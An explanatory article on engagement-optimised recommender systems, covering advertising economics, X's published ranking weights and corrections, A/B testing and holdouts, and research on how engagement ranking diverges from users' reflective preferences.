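# Engagement-optimised recommendation and personalisation: effects on autonomy, mood and purchasing

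## What engagement-optimised systems are and who pays for them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, products, adverts) for a particular user. Social networks, video services, online shops and search engines all use recommender systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. An engagement-optimised system orders items mainly by how likely it predicts the user is to click, watch, like, reply to, share or buy them. Many of the largest services that use such systems are free to users and funded by advertising. Critics link these systems to low mood, poor self-image, overspending and a loss of control over one's own time, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

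### One session on a video app

Suppose a woman opens a free video app that also has a shop. A video of a stranger mending a bicycle starts playing. She watches it to the end, swipes past a cooking clip after two seconds, and likes a video of a ride through the Alps. The fourth item is an advert for a bicycle lamp. She taps it, reaches a product page with a row of similar lamps underneath, and buys one for $20. The next morning, her phone shows a notification about the mechanic's latest video.

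Separate recommender systems chose the videos, the advert, the row of lamps and the notification. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the report of a working group on recommender systems, points out that a single platform may run many of them at once, including for comment sections, suggested accounts and the video that plays next.

Engagement is the measurable part of what she did: the taps, the like, the purchase, the seconds of watching, the return the next day. The swipe counts too, because it ended the cooking clip at two seconds. The app's operator treats these actions as behavioural signals, from which the software infers her preferences. For each video it might show next, the software predicts how likely she is to take each kind of action, combines the predictions into a weighted score, and puts the highest-scoring videos first. Moehring and colleagues regard a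 purchase, a long comment or an answer to a survey in the feed as a clearer sign of what a person wants than a click, a like or passive scrolling.

Personalisation means fitting what the app shows, or the price it charges, to data about one person. It is often combined with ranking by engagement, but an app can do either without the other. If the app showed everybody the day's most-watched videos, it would rank by engagement without personalising. It could also personalise without optimising for clicks, by ranking videos according to each user's survey answers about what had been worth their time. A law against personalised feeds would ban the survey-based feed but allow the most-watched list.

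### Attention as the scarce good

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the scarcity of attention behind these systems in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from it. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. Because "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", attention has to be rationed. He added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. When he suggested that friends count their reading time as part of the cost of their newspaper, the total usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.

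Simon argued that an information system helps office managers only if it takes in more information than it gives out, and that it should be designed to reduce the time they must spend receiving information. A recommender system is extremely good at filtering, cutting millions of videos down to a few dozen. But its owner has no reason to reduce the time users spend on it if the owner's income grows with every extra minute they stay.

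That income comes from a market with two kinds of customer. Users spend time on the service without paying, and advertisers pay for a share of that time. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 ($59.4 billion of $60.8 billion).

The adverts users see are closer to a price for the service than the time they spend on it, because they may enjoy that time. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta as a monopolist and argued that its rising "ad load", the share of posts that are adverts, was a hidden price increase. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), rejecting that argument because the adverts had also become more relevant. The court did accept that users slightly dislike adverts. Facebook shows none to a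 small group of users, and these people spend 7% more time on it. When European regulators made Meta offer versions without adverts, from €5.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users took them.

### How minutes become money

The revenue from one user is the product of four numbers: minutes spent, items seen per minute, ad load (the share of items that are adverts), and the price of each advert. For example, a user who spends 40 minutes a day on an app and sees two items a minute sees 80 items. If one item in five is an advert and advertisers pay one cent for each, she sees 16 adverts and brings in 16 cents a day. The 40 minutes is close to the 38 that EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* gives for US adults on Facebook and Instagram together. The other three figures are made up for the example.

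Suppose a better ranking keeps a user for two more minutes a day, which she would hardly notice. She sees four more items, including an average of 0.8 of an advert, worth 0.8 cents. That adds up to $2.92 a year, or $292 million across 100 million such users.

The invented figures are close to the real ones. Meta's advertising revenue for that quarter came to about 18 cents per person per day, based on the 3.60 billion people who used at least one of its apps on an average day in June. This worldwide average includes people who only send messages.

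A company can also show more adverts or charge more for each. Meta showed 14% more adverts in that quarter than a year before and charged 12% more for each, which together account for roughly the whole 27% rise in its advertising revenue (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). For the next quarter, MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) puts advertising revenue at $63.06 billion, and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) reports 10% more adverts at prices 14% higher. Meta sells adverts by auction, so better targeting can raise their price even if people don't spend more time on its apps.

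A higher ad load, meaning more adverts in the feed, reduces the time people spend in the app. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described ad load to his board as a "tax". According to the U.S. District Court, Meta sets the load separately for each user and tracks, among other things, how much adverts reduce that person's use of the app. Meta has also given up revenue to keep users' time. It expanded Reels, its short videos, even though they carry fewer adverts than the rest of the feed, because it was losing young users' time to TikTok.

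Moehring and colleagues describe the same incentive inside companies, saying that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in use and that investors reward firms that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

Subscriptions weaken a company's incentive to increase viewing, but do not remove it. In late 2025, Netflix charged $17.99 a month for its plan without adverts, whether a subscriber watched for ten hours or sixty. The extra fifty hours earned the company nothing directly, but its income depends on subscribers renewing, and viewing is a sign that they will. Netflix also sells a cheaper plan with adverts.

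A shop earns only when somebody buys. If the app in the example keeps 15% of the $20 lamp, it makes $3, about what it earns from nineteen days of adverts at 16 cents a day. The shop's owner therefore has reason to predict purchases instead of watch time and to shorten the path to checkout, which can help or harm the buyer. Many companies now combine these sources of income. EconoTimes reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and that Meta has named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible revenue.

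### From star ratings to strangers' videos

Recommender systems predate optimisation for engagement. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million in a public contest, the Netflix Prize, for software that could better predict how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. A star rating is an opinion that the customer has to make the effort to record after watching, whereas a service can collect clicks and viewing times from every customer with no extra effort on their part.

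The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a deeper reason for the change. A company may care about revenue, contented users and perhaps civic goals, but the software can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at a given moment, because nobody has a good way to connect that choice with its effect months later. Engagement can be measured for every item within seconds, so companies came to use it as a stand-in for their other goals. The kind of engagement a company picks has large consequences. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised preview pictures spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

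A second change was in where the items came from. In the early feeds of the 2000s, users saw posts from accounts they had chosen, which the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the subscription model. Reshare buttons turned this into a network model, in which posts could spread from friend to friend. In the algorithmic model, the user's connections hardly matter, and the software may draw on anything anyone has posted. Real services mix the three. Twitter ran almost purely as a network until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Instagram's users that year saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of posts already largely determined which ones they saw.

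TikTok, which came to the United States in 2018, built its main page almost entirely on algorithmic recommendation. Meta copied this approach with Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, according to the U.S. District Court, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spent most of the rest on short videos by strangers.

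The court gave several causes besides competition from TikTok. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, prediction improved, and old friend lists filled up with people users no longer knew. People also stopped posting publicly and sent private messages instead. An internal Instagram presentation attributed the decline to this shortage of friends' posts and described the ranking as an unlikely cause. The two are hard to separate, though, because people have less reason to post when few friends see their posts. In any case, the ranking now has more influence over what users see, because a feed of strangers' videos has almost none of the limits that users set on a feed of friends' posts by choosing their friends.

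### Reading the evidence

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers who spend four hours a day on a video app report lower mood than those who spend one. This correlation could arise because the app lowers their mood, because unhappy teenagers go to the app for company, or because bad sleep causes both. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and concluded that it is hard to establish causes from observational studies, in which researchers record behaviour without changing anything, even when the data are large.

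In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the change, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Companies run such trials routinely, often by withholding a new feature from some users, called a holdout group, to measure its effect. When Instagram did this with Reels, users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app than those who did not. This is strong evidence that Reels raised use, but the result does not show whether users were glad of the extra time.

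Pappalardo and colleagues stress that randomisation has a weakness on social platforms because people in the control group are still connected to people in the treatment group. If users with Reels post fewer photographs, the feeds of their friends without Reels get duller as well, and the 48% may partly reflect that. Outside researchers face a further obstacle, because they rarely get access to a platform's users or its ranking software.

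How to interpret an experiment also depends on what the experimenters changed. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a service for a time. The result measures the effect of the whole app, including its friends, news, adverts and lost sleep, and does not show which of these caused it. To study ranking, researchers have to keep people on the app and change only the choice or order of items. Facebook did this when it showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and time spent hardly changed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also studied ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. This is evidence against the algorithm, but it does not show whether people are better off without Twitter. A test of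 the interface would keep the items and their order the same and switch off a feature such as automatic playback or notifications. The Reels trial fits none of these categories cleanly, because Reels introduced new videos, a new way of choosing them and a new format all at once.

Studies of mood usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), which lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. One SD is the usual spread of a measure across people. Many effects in this field are around 0.05 SD. If people rate their mood from 0 to 10 and the SD is 2 points, that is a tenth of a point. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, a change too small to notice in a friend.

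A small drop in average mood can still matter across a population. If 10% of people score below the line at which a doctor would worry, and everyone's mood drops by 0.05 SD, the share below the line rises to about 10.9%. Among 100 million users, that is some 900,000 more people. The same average drop could also mean that 5% of users got worse by a full SD and the other 95% did not change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD at the usual threshold of statistical significance, researchers need roughly 6,300 people in each group. A trial with 200 participants that finds no significant effect is therefore almost no evidence against an effect of this size.

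## How a feed decides what to show

Each time a user opens a ranked feed, the software collects a few thousand candidate items, scores each for engagement based on the user's predicted actions, and then reorders or removes some items. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case. It was the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to the Engadget article *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

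Twitter first released code on 31 March 2023. X published a new system in January 2026, updated it in May, and in August added the weights missing from the two earlier 2026 releases. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot check that X runs the code it publishes, and X changes the settings often, so the figures below are snapshots of the public code.

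### Recording what people do

Whenever the app shows an item, it logs who saw it, whether that person liked it or replied, and how many seconds she stayed. In the bicycle session described earlier, the row for the cooking clip would record no like, no reply and two seconds of viewing. Engineers train the prediction model on enormous numbers of these rows. An item that the feed never showed has no row, so the model learns only from items that earlier versions of the feed selected.

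Most of these signals are behavioural, but users can also tell the system what they want. On Facebook, clicking "Show more" or "Show less" on a post temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Instagram's "Not interested" button has a stronger effect. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says Instagram will stop recommending posts from that author and try to demote similar posts.

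### Finding candidates

Running a large model on every post would take far too much computing power, so a less demanding search comes first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced X's August code with AI's help, describes the two main sources of posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix searches for promising posts by strangers.

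Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A toy version has two numbers, one for cycling and one for cooking. Suppose the user is (0.9, 0.1), a bicycle video is (0.8, 0.2) and a cooking clip is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying each of the user's numbers by the post's corresponding number and adding the products gives 0.74 for the bicycle video and 0.18 for the cooking clip. Real embeddings are much longer, and their numbers are learned in training, so no single number has a neat label such as "cycling".

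X's embedding for a user has a lasting part and a part that follows recent activity. A user who changes what she taps will therefore change her candidate posts, but the lasting part will still influence them. A post that no source retrieves in this first search cannot appear in the feed, however high it would have scored.

### Predicting each action

For each candidate post, X's ranking model estimates how likely a given user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, send it to a friend, report it, or follow or mute its author. It also estimates some quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, the creator Mick counts 31 scores.

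The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes it as an adaptation of the company's language model Grok-1. Where a language model predicts the next word in a sequence, the ranking model uses the sequence of a user's past actions to predict what she will do with a given post. Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* contrasts this with Twitter's 2023 system, for which engineers had designed hundreds of inputs by hand and several teams had built separate models over a decade.

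Other companies have taken the same approach. Meta's *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that treats a user's actions much as a language model treats words, and reports a 12.4% gain on an engagement measure in live tests. In *PLUM* (2025), a Google and YouTube team went further by adapting a language model already trained on text. They gave each video a short code and trained the model to output the codes of videos to recommend.

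X's feed uses a transformer to estimate how likely a user is to take each of 22 actions, such as replying to a post. It then adds up these predictions using weights that X's engineers set, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, which examined the May 2026 code. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, said the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, but this is only half right because people still decide how much each action counts.

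The learned part is harder to inspect than the weights. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged the January release less transparent than it looked. A trained model may favour one sort of post because of patterns spread over millions of numbers, so a reader can't find the preference in the code as they could if it were a hand-written rule.

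### Adding up the score

The predictions become one number through a weighted sum:

score = (probability of action 1 × its weight) + (probability of action 2 × its weight) + …

*Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (landian.news) lists 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The following example counts only likes and replies. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for post A, the post scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. If it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply for post B, that post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425. Post B ranks higher, although its predicted chance of a like is less than half of post A's.

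With these probabilities, B ranks higher whenever a reply's weight is more than three times that of a like. In every version with known weights, the ratio is well above three.

| Version | Like | Reply or comment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Twitter, first 2023 weights | 0.5 | 27 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Twitter, revised 2023 weights | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
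| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The Facebook weights come from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, and reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Facebook had announced in 2018 that it would favour "meaningful social interactions". It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. The table treats every comment as substantial.

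*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets under Twitter's first weights. Twitter soon halved that ratio. According to PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting tools, Twitter gave its largest bonus, 75, to a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

TikTok's formula has the same form. In December 2021, the New York Times published a simplified version from an internal document, without the weights. It adds up four terms: the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the expected playing time, and the chance that the user plays the video at all. Because expected playing time counts, a user can raise a video's score without touching the screen.

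Twitter's 2023 formula had no prediction of whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the omission, on the grounds that such predictions promote trashy posts that people can't help looking at. X has since added one. In the August 2026 code, each predicted second adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a predicted pause of thirty seconds adds 0.12, more than the whole score of post A.

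Even a very small chance of negative feedback can change which post ranks higher, because negative feedback has such large weights. In 2023, feedback such as "not interested in this tweet" had a weight of −74, and a report had a weight of −369. Post B scored 0.24 higher than post A, so B would lose that lead if its chance of negative feedback were 0.33 percentage points higher than A's, or about one more viewer in 300.

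*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. A report has a weight of −234, so if a viewer has one chance in 100,000 of reporting a post, the report term lowers the post's score by only 0.0023. After the August 2026 release, people divided the report weight by the weight for a like (0.5) and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

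The weights also make up for how rare some actions are. X gives 20 points for copying a post's link, forty times the 0.5 it gives for a like. If the average user likes 5% of posts and copies the link of 0.1%, the two actions add similar amounts to a post's average score, 0.025 for likes and 0.020 for copied links. The ratio of two weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a company values the two actions.

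A weight is also the same whatever the reason for the action. In the 2023 code, a hostile reply earned the same 13.5 points as a friendly one, as ernests points out in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users in February 2023, a month before Twitter released the code, comparing each person's ranked feed with their chronological feed at the same moment. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility in the ranked feed, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted.

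Efstratiou and colleagues also found that the ranked feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts. In a politically balanced subset of 376 users, the chronological feeds showed posts from about 22,900 accounts and the ranked feeds from about 11,800. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. These are correlations, and they do not isolate the effect of the reply weight from that of the rest of the system.

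A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), found that X's feed learns what users hate and shows them more of it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that this was no longer true. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. To fix this, X gave friends' posts what he called a "15x boost".

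The published code does less than that phrase suggests. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when two users follow each other and the post is an original. A likely reply to a friend therefore counts four times as much as a likely reply to anyone else, but a friend's post that nobody would answer gains almost nothing.

Some companies also use survey answers in ranking. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only four or five stars as time well spent. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would have rated the video. The predicted rating can then be included in the ranking score, as a predicted like can. X's code reserves the twelfth position in the feed for an occasional survey.

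### Adjusting the order

X's August code applies several corrections to posts' scores before choosing which posts to show. It compresses the scores of posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts.

It then reduces the scores of further posts by the same author. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of the author's posts already ranked above. Posts by strangers lose a quarter of their score, and so do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows.

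These corrections can matter as much as the weights. With the August weights, post B scored 0.17 and post A scored 0.10. If a stranger wrote B, its score falls to 0.1275, which is still higher than A's. If B is also that stranger's second post in the ranking, its score falls to 0.08, and A ranks above it.

A later step picks a set of posts that score well but do not resemble one another too closely. A single setting, which was 0.65 in August, controls the balance between score and variety. If it were 1, only the score would count.

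New authors get some help too, because the model has little data about them. In August, X could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Mick reports that by December the limit was 50,000 followers and that X tried such posts only on people who read the language of the post.

Filters determine whether X may show a post. When a user follows the author, X skips 26 of the checks it applies to posts from strangers. Some of these checks are deliberately too broad, since wrongly hiding a stranger's post harms the user less than wrongly hiding one from an account she chose to follow. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves 15 to replace any that fail the checks. Finally, it may reorder the posts again so that adverts appear beside suitable material.

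X also labels posts that seem to fish for engagement. It describes the effect of one label as "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". Mick found that the December code looks up such labels for the top 200 candidates, but the last switch that would remove the points is not public, so X may not yet be using it. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that since August, X has offered a tool that shows users some of the labels on their posts and accounts.

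### Testing changes on users

Companies mostly choose these numbers through randomised experiments, which they call A/B tests. If a higher weight on replies brings more visits and no obvious harm, the company can extend it to everyone and test the next change.

X's code shows how often a company may change a single weight. According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are exactly 10% each and the last is about 5%. This looks like trial and adjustment, though the code does not record what X measured between changes.

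Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. For the third quarter, he reported increases of 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's rival to X. He did not describe the tests behind these figures. A 5% increase would add about two minutes to the 38 minutes a day that American adults spend on Facebook and Instagram. In the earlier example, a two-minute gain was worth $292 million a year per 100 million users.

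Most such tests are too short to catch slow losses. For example, a change that makes feeds more provocative might lead users to spend 2% more time in the app but cause an extra 0.1% of them to quit for good each week. After two weeks, total use would still be 1.8% higher than in the control group, so the team would launch the change. The departures would cancel the gain after about 20 weeks, and after a year, use would be 3% lower than without the change.

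In the second week, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the groups in the share of people still using the app was already a warning. If a tenth of users are normally away in any given week, the team would need roughly 350,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Large platforms have enough users for this, but product teams rewarded for short-term gains have little reason to look for such gaps.

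A company can detect the slow losses by keeping a holdout group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved on. Meta's data scientists described such a case in 2022, when Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Their visits fell at first, which would have ended an ordinary test. Over about a year, their visits recovered and then rose above those of users who still got all their notifications.

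Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to an independent audit.

A holdout group that misses a year of changes shows their combined effect, so a company that sees use fall may not know which change to undo. Friends who have the new ranking also still affect people in the group, as in the Reels trial. X's published code contains a different sort of holdout, which can withhold a fixed share of post-and-viewer pairs. That share was set to zero in August. Even if the holdout were switched on, each viewer would still get the new ranking for other posts, so it could not show how a year of that ranking affects a person.

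Companies can also build the longer term into the target itself by rewarding items that bring people back. According to the TikTok document from 2021, the company's two targets were retention, meaning whether a user returns, and time spent. A retention target penalises a ranking that adds ten minutes of use tonight but drives the user away next week.

A user's return to the app is a weak signal about individual items. If she sees 80 items today and comes back tomorrow, her return doesn't show which of them contributed, and she may have come back because a friend sent her a message. Engineers therefore look for quicker signals that tend to precede a return, such as finishing a video or following an author, and raise the weights on those. Under a retention target, a visit made out of habit and later regretted also counts as much as one the user is glad she made.

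## Why clicks and watch time misstate what people want

Ranking by engagement rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. There is a good case for it. If the woman in the bicycle session says in a survey that she wants more documentaries, she gives up nothing by saying so, whereas watching a video takes time she could spend on something else. She also produces hundreds of behavioural signals a day and may not see a survey for months. A fraudster with a thousand false accounts can easily fake clicks, but an ordinary user has little reason to.

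People also return more often to feeds ranked by engagement than to chronological feeds, which mostly show the newest posts first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and universities. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the service and returned less often, and the gap lasted for months or years. In Meta's 2020 experiments, a semi-chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. This suggests that people get something they value from engagement ranking, since they have had years to leave if they didn't. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of engagement ranking, though, because the ranked feeds also included corrections for quality.

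Surveys have faults too. Few people answer them, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A company can also pick the wording that suits it. Cunningham (2023) says in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms try several wordings and choose between them by comparing the answers with their own measures of quality. He adds that users often express fairly positive attitudes to material that the platform considers sensitive, such as bad language and hyper-partisan politics. Critics of engagement therefore can't assume that people would choose a wholesome feed if asked.

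### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose 100 headlines are competing for ten places in a feed. Honest publishers wrote 90 of them, and at most 5% of readers click on any one of these. Dishonest publishers wrote the other ten, and because these don't have to be true, 8% of readers click on each. A feed that ranks by clicks gives all ten places to the dishonest headlines.

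Cunningham compares ranking content by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would leave shops full of beautiful, bland apples. Engagement captures a first reaction, which is good enough for a joke, because readers can judge it on the spot, but not for a factual claim. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

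The size of this problem is hard to measure from the posts people see. If a feed penalises poor quality, it shows a poor post only when the post's predicted engagement is very high. Quality and engagement will then appear negatively correlated among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Removing the ranking does not necessarily help either. In Meta's 2020 experiments, the semi-chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because it also removed some of the quality corrections.

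Longer tests expose some of the damage. Facebook switched off many of its quality corrections for a random group of users. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

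Cunningham concludes that company leaders care about retention and treat engagement as a means to it. But retention is also only a proxy for what people want. Demoting sensitive posts often lowers retention, so a company that targets retention alone has a reason not to demote them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that recommender systems built for retention often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, and sometimes make them worse.

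### A user with two selves

Inferring what people want from what they do is harder than predicting what they will do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. If she eats biscuits at midnight and regrets it every morning, the pantry will accurately predict her behaviour and order more biscuits, although her reflective preference, what she wants when she thinks it over, is for fewer.

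Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume the company wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from the company misreading users' behaviour, not from greed.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how her sessions tend to go. Only the reflective self's preferences count towards her welfare.

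Suppose every item is a one-minute video and a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 to her. While she is still interested, the average video is worth v = 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. After each video, there is a chance q = 0.9 that she is still interested, so her interest lasts for ten videos on average and she gains 5 in total. The last number is p, which the researchers call moreishness: the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. Once her interest has run out, she watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Each gives her nothing and costs her a minute. This gives two formulas:

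average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

| Feed | p | q | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 videos, but one session is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 7. A company that sees only the length of her sessions can't tell the two feeds apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, her sessions lengthen until, at 15 videos, they are worth 0 to her. With p at 0.85, a session would leave her worse off than not opening the app, so she stops opening it. The researchers suggest this is why people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often the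 platform's heaviest users.

In the model, a user comes back as long as a session is worth more than zero to her. Her return is therefore evidence that the app is better than nothing, but it doesn't distinguish a session worth 1 from one worth 7.

More engagement isn't always bad for her, even when it comes from the impulsive self. Suppose more gripping videos are also better, so that v rises by 0.4 times p. At p = 0.5 she watches 11 videos and her welfare is 6, up from 5 at p = 0. Her welfare then falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero at nearly 19 videos. A company would serve her best by lengthening her sessions from 10 videos to 11 and stopping there, but in its own data every further increase would also look like an improvement.

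These numbers are invented, and the model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge but doesn't show how often they do. It also leaves out habit, although watching today makes it harder to resist watching tomorrow. Treating the reflective self as the real one is also a choice, close to what philosophers call giving priority to second-order desires. In experiments, some people choose to limit their own phone use, which is consistent with the idea of a divided user.

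Companies also lack data on the value of what the user gave up. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives the example of a highly rated restaurant across town. A company can't tell from the restaurant's popularity whether a particular diner would have been happier at a café round the corner.

### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Researchers can test whether a real feed has this fault by asking people about the posts it picks for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of this kind. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and, in February 2023, recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. The number and month match those of Efstratiou and colleagues, so the two studies probably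 share a sample and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them from view while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets, about twenty, in random order and without adverts. They answered questions about the tweet's author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The newest tweets served as a baseline for people's own choices of whom to follow, because if people simply liked following angry accounts, those tweets would be angry too.

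| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

An SD here is the spread of ratings in the chronological feed, so these figures can't be compared with effects on people's general mood. The political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD).

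The researchers expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep the rankings that bring users back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Overall, people liked the tweets that engagement ranking picked very slightly more than the newest tweets. Twitter's own tests found that people also spent more time with the ranked feed. But for political tweets, people said they preferred the newest ones.

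The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and the audit captured only the top of each feed at a single time. Twitter's ranking has changed a great deal since. Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, though they rated specific tweets in private.

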